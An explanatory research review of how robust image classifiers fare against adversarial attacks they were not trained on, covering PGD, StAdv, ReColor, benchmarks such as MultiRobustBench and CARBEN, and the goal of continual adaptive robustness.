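# Adapting deployed robust image classifiers to newly discovered attacks

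## What is a robust image classifier, and what makes an attack new to it?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as airplane, cat or truck. Networks that label ordinary photographs very accurately still mislabel photographs that someone has slightly altered to fool them. Researchers call such an altered image an adversarial example, and to a person it usually looks just like the original. A classifier is robust to the extent that it still labels adversarial examples correctly. There are fairly good methods for making classifiers robust, as long as the developers know beforehand which alterations to expect.

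Classifiers trained to withstand one kind of attack often fail against another. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) describes an organization that deploys a classifier trained to withstand small changes to pixel values. Later, a research group publishes an attack that nudges pixels slightly out of position instead. In the paper's experiments, one classifier trained against ℓ2 changes (changes to pixel values with a limited total size) correctly labeled 91.17% of unaltered test images and 69.7% of images under ℓ2 attack, but only 2.08% under the pixel-shifting attack. Random guessing among the ten labels would have scored about 10%. The organization now has to repair a classifier that people already rely on, and would like to do so quickly and without losing the protection it already had.

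### Attacks, and training against them

An attack type is a family of allowed changes to an image. The attack strength ε limits how large these changes may be. Together, they determine the set C(x) of altered images that the attacker may use for each image x. For ℓ2 changes at strength 0.5, C(x) contains every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ 0.5. Researchers choose ε small enough that every image in C(x) should have the same true label as x.

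The attacker wants the image in C(x) on which the classifier does worst. Write h for the classifier, y for the correct label and L for the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The attack is then a maximization:

P(x, y, h) = argmax over x′ in C(x) of L(h(x′), y)

The usual assumption is that the attacker knows the classifier completely, weights included, and can therefore compute how the loss responds to each pixel.

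Finding the exact maximum is out of reach for networks of useful size, so attackers search for a good approximation. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which in this use climbs the loss, whatever its name suggests. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, describe it as two alternating moves, a step and a projection. In full it goes like this:

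1. Starting from the original image, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This is the direction in which a tiny change raises the loss fastest.
2. Take a step of a chosen size. Under an ℓ2 limit the best step follows the gradient itself. Under an ℓ∞ limit, which caps each pixel value separately, it follows only the gradient's sign, so every value moves by the same amount, up or down.
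3. If the new image lies outside C(x), project it back to the nearest allowed one. For ℓ2 that means shrinking the whole change until its length is ε. For ℓ∞ it means trimming each value's change to ε.
4. Repeat from the new image.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training of the network. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ so that the average loss on the training images becomes small. Adversarial training makes the average worst-case loss small instead:

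min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ in C(x) of L(h_θ(x′), y) ]

For each batch of images, the trainer first approximates the attacker's inner maximum by holding the weights fixed and running PGD on every image. The trainer then takes a step toward the outer minimum by adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. On the next batch, PGD attacks the adjusted network. This is slow because, with the ten PGD steps that Dai and colleagues use, each batch takes ten gradient computations for the attack and one more to update the weights. The delay becomes a problem when a new attack is already in circulation.

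The formula constrains the classifier only within the set C(x). The classifier also gains some robustness to other kinds of change, but training doesn't guarantee this.

### What the main attacks do to an image

Most of the numerical results in this field come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers, scaled here to between 0 and 1. The ℓp attacks alter these numbers and differ only in how they measure the overall size of the change.

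An ℓ∞ attack may change every pixel value by at most ε. ε is usually 8/255, or eight levels on the scale from 0 to 255. The attack adds faint noise to the whole picture.

An ℓ2 attack limits the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. At the usual limit of 0.5, the attacker can move a single value by half its range, all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels each, or anything in between. Changing every value by eight levels, as the ℓ∞ attack allows, gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Moving one value by half its range exceeds the ℓ∞ limit by a factor of about sixteen. So each attack allows changes that the other forbids, even though both only add small numbers to pixels.

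An ℓ1 attack limits the sum of the absolute changes, which suits an attacker who wants to alter a few values a lot. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compares defenses, some of which were trained with ℓ1 changes of up to 2000/255, or about 7.84, enough to move seven values from one end of the scale to the other.

StAdv, the pixel-shifting attack of the opening case, gives each pixel of the new image a small arrow that points to a spot in the original, and the pixel takes its color from there (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018, *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*). When the spot falls between pixels, as it usually does, the new color is a weighted blend of the four nearest. A penalty on differences between neighboring arrows makes the picture bend smoothly instead of breaking up. Sliding a whole photograph over by one pixel can produce a large ℓ2 distance even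 though people see the same photograph, so an ℓ2 limit is a poor guide to this sort of change. The bending is also hard to see. In 2,740 trials, people shown an original next to its altered version picked the altered one as more realistic 47.01% of the time, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the two apart.

The usual StAdv strength is 0.05. Dai and colleagues use this number as a bound in their 2025 paper and credit it to the original StAdv paper. But in that paper, Xiao and colleagues use 0.05 as the weight of the smoothness penalty in their main experiments, and their formula puts no fixed cap on the arrows.

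ReColor applies a single function to every color in an image, so pixels that matched before still match afterwards. The attacker can make every pixel of a given red slightly lighter, but cannot lighten only some of them. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) introduced the attack as ReColorAdv in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*. They store the function as a grid of points in color space, search for a new color at each point, and interpolate in between, with a penalty that makes similar colors change in similar ways. The usual strength of 0.06 limits the change along each axis of CIELUV, a color coordinate system in which distance roughly matches the difference people see. For red, green and blue values, they allow a change of 0.1, about 25 levels out of 255 and three times the usual ℓ∞ limit, because people notice uniform changes less.

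Removing color did little to defend against ReColor when Laidlaw and Feizi tried it. Under the attack, an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier scored 3.0%, and a version that first converted every image to grayscale scored 4.1%. The gain was presumably small because the attack can alter brightness as well as hue.

Strength is measured in different units for different types of attack, so a StAdv attack of strength 0.05 isn't necessarily weaker than an ℓ2 attack of strength 0.5.

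### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a given attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines it more strictly, counting an image only if the classifier labels it correctly under every allowed change. Checking every change is impractical, since for ℓp limits the exact computation is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images the classifier still labels correctly, which gives an upper bound on the true figure. A careless search misses adversarial examples and so overstates the classifier's robustness.

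This happened often enough that Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers under fixed conditions, with ℓ∞ at 8/255 and ℓ2 at 0.5 as the settings for CIFAR-10. It excludes classifiers that give no usable gradients, that behave randomly, or that solve an optimization problem for each prediction, since such designs often frustrate the search without removing the weakness. The test itself is AutoAttack, now the standard one for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ robustness. It runs four attacks in order, each on the images that survived the ones before:

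- a PGD variant that sets its own step sizes and climbs the usual training loss;
- the same variant with a loss based on the gaps between the network's raw class scores;
- a targeted attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- the Square Attack, which only queries the classifier and needs no gradients.

AutoAttack needs no tuning, so nobody can accidentally weaken it by choosing bad settings. These experiments have no equivalent for StAdv or ReColor. Dai and colleagues test those two attacks with a 20-step search, and the resulting figures may well overstate the classifiers' robustness more than their ℓp figures do.

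With several attacks in play there are two common ways to get a single number. Average accuracy is the mean of the robust accuracies. Union accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every attack in the set. Take five test images and two attacks:

| Image | Under ℓ2 | Under StAdv | Under both in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | fails |
| 2 | right | wrong | fails |
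| 3 | right | wrong | fails |
| 4 | right | right | survives |
| 5 | right | right | survives |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 40% |

The average accuracy is 70%, but the union accuracy is 40%, lower than the accuracy on either attack, because the two attacks succeed on different images. If the ℓ2 attack had succeeded on image 2 instead of image 1, the average would be the same and the union accuracy would be 60%. This also happens with real classifiers. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against ℓ2 changes and tested it on ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv and ReColor. Its lowest accuracy on a single attack was 7.8%, on StAdv. The mean of the four accuracies works out to about 37%, and the union accuracy was 4.0%.

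Union accuracy is the relevant measure for security, because an attacker who can choose an attack for each image will choose one that works. But it still assumes the attacker uses only one attack per image. Laidlaw and Feizi also combined attacks. A classifier trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, scored 59.2% under ReColor and 26.6% under StAdv, but 17.5% when they applied both to the same image.

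Besides CIFAR-10, researchers regularly use CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in a hundred classes, and ImageNette, which has ten classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. All three are small by the standards of computer vision, mostly because larger datasets take more computing time. Dai and colleagues limited their 2023 benchmark to CIFAR-10 and named running time as the obstacle to using larger images and networks.

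### What counts as new

An attack is new to a defender if it is outside the defender's knowledge set, the 2023 benchmark paper's term for the attacks the defender may use in training. It can be new in this sense no matter how long other people have known about it.

Robust accuracy can fall because someone has found a better way to search for adversarial images or because a new type of attack has appeared. *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) separates the ideal attack, meaning the true worst case within C(x), from the procedure that searches for it. Suppose someone invents a better search for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 and a classifier's robust accuracy falls. The attacker is still limited to the same changes, so the classifier was always that weak and the old measurement overestimated its robustness. A new attack type changes C(x) by adding images that were outside the old set.

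An attack of a familiar type at a new strength is a borderline case. *MultiRobustBench* counts each type at each strength as a separate attack, so nine types at twenty strengths make 180 attacks. By that count, an ℓ2 attack with a limit of 0.51 is new to a classifier trained for ℓ2 changes up to 0.50, though the classifier's accuracy would probably fall only slightly. Doubling the limit from 0.5 to 1 matters more, and Dai and colleagues include it among the updates they study.

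Adapting to new classes or new sources of images is a different problem from adapting to a new attack. Adding bicycles to the things a classifier should recognize changes the list of labels, and switching to a different camera changes the distribution of images x, but neither enlarges the set of alterations an attacker can make. Blur, fog and other common corruptions also differ from attacks, because nobody chooses them to cause an error. RobustBench ranks classifiers on corruptions separately and averages over the kinds of corruption, whereas for attacks it uses the worst case.

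In experiments, an attack is new only in the sense that researchers leave it out of the first round of training. The 2025 experiments do this with StAdv, which dates from 2018, and ReColor, which dates from 2019. The researchers already know how to generate these attacks and roughly how strong to make them. A defender who meets an attack nobody has described yet will not have this knowledge.

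## How well do robust classifiers withstand attacks they were not trained on?

Against attacks they were not trained on, robust classifiers tend to keep a good part of their accuracy on average but lose nearly all of it on at least one attack.

### MultiRobustBench

Before 2023, most papers on multiple attacks tested a handful of attack types at one strength each, and each paper chose its own handful. Dai and colleagues built MultiRobustBench to make such results comparable. They ran its 180 attacks against 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, 2,880 evaluations in all. The nine attack types, each at twenty strengths, are:

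- ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes to pixel values;
- StAdv, and a relative of it called the elastic attack, which blurs its field of arrows so that neighboring pixels move together;
- ReColor;
- two JPEG attacks, which alter the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression stores, under an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ limit;
- LPIPS attacks, which limit how much the internal activations of a second neural network may change.

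Because running all twenty strengths on every image would take too long, Dai and colleagues use binary search to find the lowest strength at which the classifier mislabels each image, which takes four or five runs. For ℓp attacks, they also drop two of AutoAttack's four components. For StAdv, they set the weight of the smoothness penalty to 0.0025/ε, where ε is the attack strength. At ε = 0.05, the weight is 0.05, the value used in the original StAdv paper.

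How to interpret a classifier's score depends on which attacks the defender knew about when training it. In the full-knowledge setting, the defender knows exactly the attacks in the test set. In the partial-knowledge setting, the defender knows only some of them. In the no-knowledge setting, the defender knows none of them, as when a defender prepares for faint noise and the attacker pastes a patch over part of the picture.

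The leaderboard lists the share of test conditions that each classifier's training covered, counting the unaltered images as one condition. The highest share among the 16 classifiers is 11.60%. Training against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 covers four of the twenty ℓ2 strengths and the unaltered images, or 5 of 181 conditions (2.76%).

### The competitiveness ratio

Attacks differ in difficulty, so a raw accuracy can mislead. If even a classifier trained specially against some attack gets only 20% of images right, a general-purpose classifier that gets 18% has done well. Dai and colleagues therefore divide by what a specialist achieves. For a classifier h and an attack P, the competitiveness ratio is

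CR(h, P) = 100 × acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

where acc(h, P) is the robust accuracy of h. The ideal value of acc*(P) would be the best accuracy any classifier could reach on P. Since nobody knows this number, the benchmark uses the mean accuracy of three ResNet-18 networks trained against P alone. (ResNet is a standard family of image networks, and the number counts the layers.) A larger or better-trained network can beat the specialist and score above 100 on an attack.

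The average ratio is the mean over all attacks, and the worst-case ratio is the lowest value for any attack. Here is an invented example with three attacks:

| Attack | Classifier's accuracy | Specialist's accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, weak | 72% | 80% | 90 |
| StAdv | 15% | 75% | 20 |
| ℓ∞, strong | 14% | 20% | 70 |

The average ratio is 60 and the worst-case ratio is 20. The classifier is least accurate on the strong ℓ∞ attack, but its worst ratio is on StAdv, because a specialist does much better on that attack.

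A second metric, the stability constant (lower is better), measures how abruptly accuracy falls when the attacker moves from a known attack to another of about the same difficulty. The difficulty of an attack is the specialist's error rate on it. Suppose the specialists' error rates are 30% on a known ℓ2 attack and 32% on a StAdv attack, and the classifier's accuracy is 68% on the first and 8% on the second. Accuracy changes by 60 points for a 2-point change in difficulty, a ratio of 30. The stability constant is the largest such ratio over all pairs of a known attack and a test attack that differ by at most 3 points in difficulty.

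The published stability constants range from 1.75 to 5,823, which is odd for a quotient of this kind. Two accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points, so a constant of 5,823 must come from two attacks whose difficulty differs by less than 0.02 points. Retraining the specialists would probably change their error rates by more than that. The constant of 1.75 belongs to a classifier trained without any attack, so only unaltered images count as known and there is little to compare. The stability constant therefore seems to be a rough indication at most, and Dai and colleagues compare it only between defenses trained on the same attack.

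### What the 16 classifiers scored

A classifier trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together, with additional training images, had the best average ratio, 67.76, and labeled 88.87% of unaltered images correctly. A classifier trained only against ℓ2 changes, but with a million synthetic images, came second at 65.44. This was slightly better than the same three-attack method without additional data, which came third at 63.54.

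The best worst-case ratio was 3.30.

The figure of 3.30 is a ratio, meaning that the classifier's accuracy on the worst attack was 3.3% of the specialist's. The 2024 position paper by Dai and colleagues, which shares several authors with the benchmark, reports it as 3.3% robustness, as though it were an accuracy. The actual accuracy must be lower, since it would reach 3.3% only if the specialist had labeled every image correctly. If the specialist had scored 60%, the classifier would have scored about 2%.

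That accuracy is well below the 10% that random guessing would get. Altering an image doesn't affect a random guess, so a program that guessed at random would have a worst-case ratio of at least 10, three times that of the best defense on the leaderboard. The worst-case ratio is also fairly generous to the defender, because it uses one attack for the whole test set. An attacker who picked the best attack for each image, as union accuracy assumes, would do at least as well and usually better.

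The three classifiers with the best worst-case results labeled only 72.47%, 71.58% and 72.14% of unaltered images correctly, the lowest figures of all 16. Dai and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and robustness to the worst attack. Sixteen classifiers with different architectures and training data are weak evidence for this, and the gains in worst-case robustness are tiny. Few organizations would give up 17 points of accuracy on ordinary images to raise a worst-case ratio to 3.30.

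Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to withstand. Averaged over the twenty attack strengths, the highest ratios any classifier achieved were 38.48 on the elastic attack and 50.35 on StAdv. Neither came from a classifier in the top three by overall average.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Two of the three top performers in the worst case used perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi designed for attacks the defender hasn't seen. The ℓp limits, StAdv and ReColor each cover some of the changes that people barely notice. PAT is meant to cover them all, so that one round of training also protects against future attacks.

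PAT needs a distance between images that matches what people see, so it uses LPIPS, which passes both images through a trained network such as AlexNet and measures how far apart their internal activations are. LPIPS agrees with human judgments of similarity better than ℓp distances do. For instance, shifting a photograph by one pixel should change these activations much less than it changes the pixel values.

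The attacker may then use any image within a given LPIPS distance of the original. Laidlaw and colleagues search this set in two ways. One works like PGD, with an LPIPS limit in place of the ℓp limit. The other lets images exceed the limit but subtracts a penalty from the attacker's objective when they do. PAT trains on images generated by a faster version of the penalty method.

LPIPS only approximates human vision, and the search only approximates the worst image. If both were exact, a classifier that withstood all small LPIPS changes would withstand every barely visible attack, including those nobody has invented. The PAT classifier on the leaderboard had the best StAdv ratio, 50.35, without training on StAdv, but its worst-case ratio was only 3.04. Adding variation regularization, which penalizes how much the network's outputs vary under attack, raised the worst-case ratio to 3.30, the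 best on the leaderboard.

The main gap appears to be robustness to elastic attacks. Dai and colleagues tracked a smaller PAT classifier over 200 epochs (passes through the training images). Its worst ratio was generally highest at the end of training for every untrained attack type except elastic, where it fell. They then added elastic attacks to the training, using whichever of the elastic and LPIPS attacks gave the higher loss. The curves hardly changed, so including an attack in training did not guarantee robustness to it. Perhaps the LPIPS attack nearly always gave the higher loss, so the network trained on few elastic images.

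### Network size, training length and extra data

Larger networks, more data and longer training often make a classifier more robust to the attack used in training, though long training can also cause overfitting. Dai and colleagues tested whether these choices also help against other attacks. They trained their own ResNets with LPIPS, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks and, in further tests, with a mixture of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

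Dai and colleagues compared ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. The two smaller networks generally had higher competitiveness ratios, regardless of the attack used in training. With ℓ∞ training, ResNet-101 was much more accurate on unaltered images but had lower ratios than the two smaller networks. They conclude that large networks are more likely to overfit to the attack types seen in training.

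This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit every attack. In the LPIPS tests, larger networks tended to do better on StAdv and ReColor. All four sizes also shared one learning-rate schedule, which may have suited the small ones better. The researchers used accuracy on the test images to choose which epoch of each network to evaluate, which makes the comparison less reliable. The top three models by average ratio on the main leaderboard are all WideResNet-28-10s, which are considerably larger than a ResNet-18, though they also differ in training. A defender shouldn't expect a bigger network to help against new attacks, but it would be premature to choose a small one for that reason alone.

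Longer training raised the average ratio in every setting but lowered the worst-case ratio. With ℓ2 or ℓ∞ training, the worst-case ratio dropped quickly during the first 50 epochs and then stayed about level. A network with random initial weights effectively guesses, so it gets about 10% of images right under any attack. As it learns to use the content of the image, it also develops weaknesses that an attacker can exploit.

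For the data test, each training batch combined 150 original images with 350 from a set of a million synthetic ones. The synthetic images raised both the average ratio and the accuracy on unaltered images. Their effect on the worst-case ratio depended on the attack used in training:

| Training attack | Effect of synthetic images on worst-case ratio |
|---|---|
| LPIPS | about the same |
| ℓ∞ | about the same |
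| ℓ2 | lower |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | higher |

The effect of extra data varied greatly between attacks, which the LPIPS result alone does not show. Extra data improved results against LPIPS, ℓp and JPEG attacks, made no difference against the elastic attack, and made results against StAdv and ReColor significantly worse. The overall worst-case result barely changed because the elastic attack mostly determined it.

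LPIPS training with synthetic data reached an average ratio of 69.14, which Dai and colleagues call better than anything on their leaderboard. But they used weaker ℓp attacks in these tests to save time, and they warn that the scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's. The higher score may therefore come partly from the easier test.

### ImageNet-UA and CARBEN

MultiRobustBench took its elastic and JPEG attacks from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which proposed ImageNet-UA, a set of six attacks that developers are supposed to use only for testing. Besides ℓ1, elastic and JPEG attacks, the set has three that simulate fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. In the snow attack, for example, the attacker adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes to cause an error. The adjusted flakes were fainter than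 random heavy snow but fooled the classifier more often.

For each attack, Kang and colleagues add up the classifier's accuracies at six strengths, divide by the sum of the specialists' accuracies, and multiply by 100. The final score is the mean over the six attacks. MultiRobustBench computes its average competitiveness ratio similarly, but divides at each strength separately, which gives very strong attacks as much weight as weak ones.

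They trained 48 classifiers on a hundred classes of ImageNet. Four of the results show what happened as the training attack got stronger:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score on ℓ∞ | Score on the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Some ℓ∞ training helped a great deal against the other attacks. Training against much stronger ℓ∞ changes improved the ℓ∞ score further but lowered the held-out score by more than ten points. The ℓ2 classifier had the best held-out score and beat the classifier trained on weak ℓ∞ changes on the ℓ∞ score too. A developer who looked only at ℓ∞ results would have picked the ε = 32 classifier, which is a poor choice against the other attacks. These scores probably overstate the robustness of all the classifiers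 somewhat, because Kang and colleagues used targeted attacks, in which the attacker must produce one particular wrong label. Later work uses a revised set of eight attacks.

An attacker can also apply several changes to the same image. *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) sets up a leaderboard for this case, in which the attacker combines an ℓ∞ change with changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. Each change works on the result of the one before, so the attacker searches for the best order as well as the best settings. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022), by the same group, introduces this composite attack and a form of adversarial training against it.

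On CIFAR-10, the classifier with that training scored 41.92% under AutoAttack and 21.70% under the full composite attack. The third-placed entry scored 66.10% under AutoAttack but only 4.88% under the composite attack. Hsiung and colleagues also re-ranked the top ten ℓ∞ classifiers from RobustBench under the composite attack. The rank correlation with AutoAttack was 0.38, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They take this as evidence that ℓp tests measure robustness incompletely. That is surely right, but this correlation is weak evidence for it. Ten classifiers are few, and the top ten of any ranking are likely to have similar scores, so almost any new test would reorder them.

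CARBEN's results are also weaker evidence about unseen attacks than they first appear. Its leading classifier had trained on the kinds of changes used in the test, so the test is close to the full-knowledge setting. Dai and colleagues object that changing the hue or brightness of a whole picture is a much weaker attack than ReColor or StAdv, which give the attacker far more values to adjust. Both criticisms seem fair. CARBEN is still useful for testing combinations of attacks, which MultiRobustBench leaves out.

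### Newer results

The MultiRobustBench leaderboard site still describes the 2023 test, with the same attacks and CIFAR-10 as the only dataset. It invites researchers to submit new defenses and attacks.

*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents a testing program with more than 50 attacks, including ℓp, spatial and color-type attacks on images, and reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness on leading CIFAR-10 classifiers. Talluri also ranks worst-case robustness to multiple attacks first among five open problems, using scores he assigned himself. The paper is a single-author preprint and has some careless arithmetic. It gives the product of MultiRobustBench's 16 models, nine attacks and 20 strengths as 180 instead of 2,880. I would not put much weight on the exact size of the gap, though its direction agrees with the other results here.

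*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) addresses attacks of unfamiliar strength rather than unfamiliar type. Its training method varies the attack strength at random, with extra weight on unaltered images. With N nonzero strengths and a weight M, the chance of drawing an unaltered image is M/(M + N), and the N strengths share the rest equally. With ten strengths and M = 5, a third of the draws would be unaltered. This could help a defender who knows the type of attack but not its strength.

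The most informative recent test is by Dai and colleagues (2025), who trained each classifier on one attack type and tested it on twelve: ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv, ReColor and the eight revised ImageNet-UA attacks, each at one fixed strength. A classifier trained against ℓ2 changes had an average accuracy of 44.25% and a union accuracy of 0.10%. One trained against ℓ∞ changes had an average accuracy of 48.66% and a union accuracy of 1.31%.

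### How much depends on the choice of attacks

A skeptic could say that a worst-case score mostly reflects how many attacks the organizers tried and how strong they made them. Adding an attack to the test can lower the worst-case score but never raise it, and any classifier will fail against enough attacks at high enough strengths.

MultiRobustBench tests attacks up to an ℓ2 limit of 2.5, five times the usual one, and up to about three times the usual ℓ∞ limit. Changes that large may sometimes alter what the picture shows, in which case the classifier is not wrong to change its label. Kang and colleagues found that attack strength alone can reverse the conclusion about whether a classifier is robust. Their ℓ2-trained classifier seemed to withstand weak elastic attacks quite well, and only stronger ones showed that it was vulnerable.

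Dividing by a specialist's accuracy partly corrects for this, since the specialist also struggles with extreme attacks. But the benchmark compares one classifier with a different specialist for every attack, and perhaps no single network could match them all. Nobody knows how high the worst-case ratio can go. The order of the top classifiers also depends on the formula. When Dai and colleagues divided the lowest accuracy by the lowest specialist accuracy, instead of taking the lowest ratio, the same three classifiers led in reverse order.

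The twelve-attack comparison avoids the extreme strengths, but its union accuracies are still close to zero. The best of its ten classifiers, trained with a penalty on changes in its outputs, reached 8.36%, also below guessing. Excessive strengths therefore don't fully explain the poor worst-case accuracy.

The near-zero union accuracy depends heavily on a single attack type, StAdv. The ℓ2-trained classifier scored 0.79% under StAdv, and its next-lowest score was 14.99%, under Pixel. The ℓ∞-trained classifier's two lowest scores were 6.34% under StAdv and 20.57% under Pixel. Without StAdv, both classifiers would beat guessing on each remaining attack. Their union accuracy would be lower than their Pixel scores, but probably not as close to zero as it is now.

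I don't think this is a good defense of the classifiers. StAdv is a published attack that people have trouble seeing, and an attacker could use it. A defender can reasonably exclude an attack because it is infeasible in practice or changes the true label, but not merely because it lowers the score.

The average also depends on which attacks are included, though this gets less attention. Five of MultiRobustBench's nine attack types, or 100 of its 180 attacks, put an ℓp limit on changes to pixel values or JPEG coefficients. In the extra-data test with LPIPS training, robustness to all five types improved, while robustness to StAdv and ReColor fell. A classifier trained on ℓp changes therefore has an advantage in the average, and a benchmark with more spatial and color attacks could well have different leaders.

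## What should a defender who keeps meeting new attacks aim for?

Every classifier in these tests nearly always fails against at least one attack, so a defender should expect that some attack will eventually succeed. A classifier usually counts as robust if its error on a fixed set of attacks is low, but this definition leaves out what the defender does after an attack succeeds. Dai, Xiang, Wu and Mittal argue in their 2024 position paper that recovery should be part of the goal.

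Suppose two organizations deploy the same ℓ2-trained classifier, and then someone publishes StAdv. One organization repairs its classifier in a day and the other takes a month. Their classifiers had the same robust accuracy, but attackers have about thirty times as long to exploit the second one.

The position paper calls its goal continual adaptive robustness (CAR), which means staying robust to known attacks and recovering quickly after each new one. *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (2024) similarly aims to keep up with a stream of new attacks without losing robustness to old ones or accuracy on unaltered images. Recovery is also central to the broader goal of adversarial resilience.

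The value of a quick recovery depends on the application. Dai and colleagues list content moderation, face authentication and autonomous vehicles as possible uses for their 2025 method. A moderation system checks images all day, so shortening its exposure to a new attack from a month to a day would prevent most of the harm. A vehicle may crash the first time an attack makes it misread a road sign, and the update then protects only other vehicles. For uses like this, resisting unknown attacks matters much more than recovering from them.

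### The definition

Let T(P) be the time at which the defender learns of attack P. The knowledge set at time t is then K(t) = {P : T(P) ≤ t}, and it only grows. The union loss of a classifier h at time t is

U(h, t) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over P in K(t) of L(h(P(x, y, h)), y) ]

If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, U is 100% minus the union accuracy on the known attacks.

The defender chooses a grace period Δt and two tolerances, with 0 < δ_known < δ_unknown. In the 2025 paper's version of the definition, a defense achieves CAR if the classifier h_t in service at each time t > 0 meets these conditions:

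- If the defender learned of any attack less than Δt ago, U(h_t, t) ≤ δ_unknown.
- Otherwise, U(h_t, t) ≤ δ_known.

In a hypothetical timeline, an organization that has known about ℓ2 attacks for years deploys a classifier on day 0. It learns of StAdv on day 30 and of ReColor on day 60. The grace period is 7 days, and the error tolerances are 50% and 90%.

| Days | Known attacks | Tolerance in force |
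|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | ℓ2 | 50% |
| 30 to 37 | ℓ2, StAdv | 90% |
| 37 to 60 | ℓ2, StAdv | 50% |
| 60 to 67 | ℓ2, StAdv, ReColor | 90% |
| 67 onward | ℓ2, StAdv, ReColor | 50% |

The ordinary ℓ2-trained classifier from the 2025 experiments would fail even the looser tolerance on day 30, although that tolerance allows 90% error, the same as random guessing among ten classes. The classifier gets 2.08% of images right under StAdv, so its union error rises to at least 97.92%. In a conference talk, Dai and colleagues drew the timeline with each updated classifier arriving at the end of its grace period. Until then, the defender must rely on the old classifier against an attack it never trained on, and so must prepare for δ_unknown before knowing what the attack will be.

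The definition applies the looser tolerance to all known attacks, including old ones, so a defender could give up most of the ℓ2 robustness for a week while repairing the classifier against StAdv. And if new attacks arrive every five days and the grace period is seven, the stricter tolerance never applies. A simple fix would be to always apply δ_known to attacks older than Δt and use δ_unknown only for newer ones. The defender should be able to meet this requirement easily, because leaving the old classifier in place during the grace period also preserves its old robustness.

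The position paper also requires good accuracy on unaltered images throughout. The 2025 version has no separate condition for this, though the union loss provides some protection. The attacker can normally leave an image unchanged, so the error on unaltered images can't exceed the ideal union error. But during the grace period this only guarantees an error of at most 90%, which no organization would accept, so a separate condition is worth keeping.

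### Who finds the attack first

The position paper gives the attacker and the defender separate knowledge sets that both grow over time. An attack can enter either set first, depending on who discovers it.

When a research group publishes a new attack, attackers and defenders can both read the paper. The defender then knows to update the classifier and can usually generate training images from the paper's description. When the defender's own security team finds the attack, the defender may finish the update before any attacker knows about the weakness.

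An adversary who discovers an attack privately has no reason to announce it, so the classifier may stay vulnerable until someone notices. The 2025 definition doesn't account for this, because T(P) is the time when the defender learns of the attack. A defense could satisfy the definition for a year while an attacker fooled it with nearly every image. Defenders who never look for new attacks would find the definition easier to meet. Measuring the delay from the attacker's discovery would be more meaningful, though usually nobody could check it until afterwards.

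Dai and colleagues acknowledge that CAR assumes the defender can discover new attacks. For attacks that are kept private, they call for monitoring that detects the attack and synthesizes it for training. Synthesis is an additional step because adversarial training needs a procedure that can attack any training image, and a few intercepted images don't directly provide one.

Detection is already difficult. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, left a classifier unchanged and trained a second network to check its answers. The system rejects an image when the second network gives too little probability to the label the classifier chose. They trained the checker on ℓ∞ attacks only and then attacked both networks together. The bypass rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that the checker let through:

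| Dataset | Bypass rate, ℓ∞ attack used in training | Bypass rate, unseen ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.23% | 95.63% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.90% | 94.53% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 51.30% | 37.60% |

On CIFAR-10, the checker rejected 4.37% of the ℓ2 adversarial examples and 5.55% of ordinary images, so it was useless for detecting this attack at that setting.

The STL-10 result is the opposite, possibly because the images are larger. The ℓ2 limit was 3.0 for all three datasets. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can reach an ℓ2 length of only 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, but about 5.2 on an STL-10 image, which is normally 96 pixels square. The unseen attack was therefore probably weaker, relative to the training attack, on STL-10. The test also assumes an attacker who knows the detector completely, so a less informed attacker might get caught more often. Still, a defender can't count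 on a detector trained on known attacks to catch an unknown one.

### Retraining every time, or never updating

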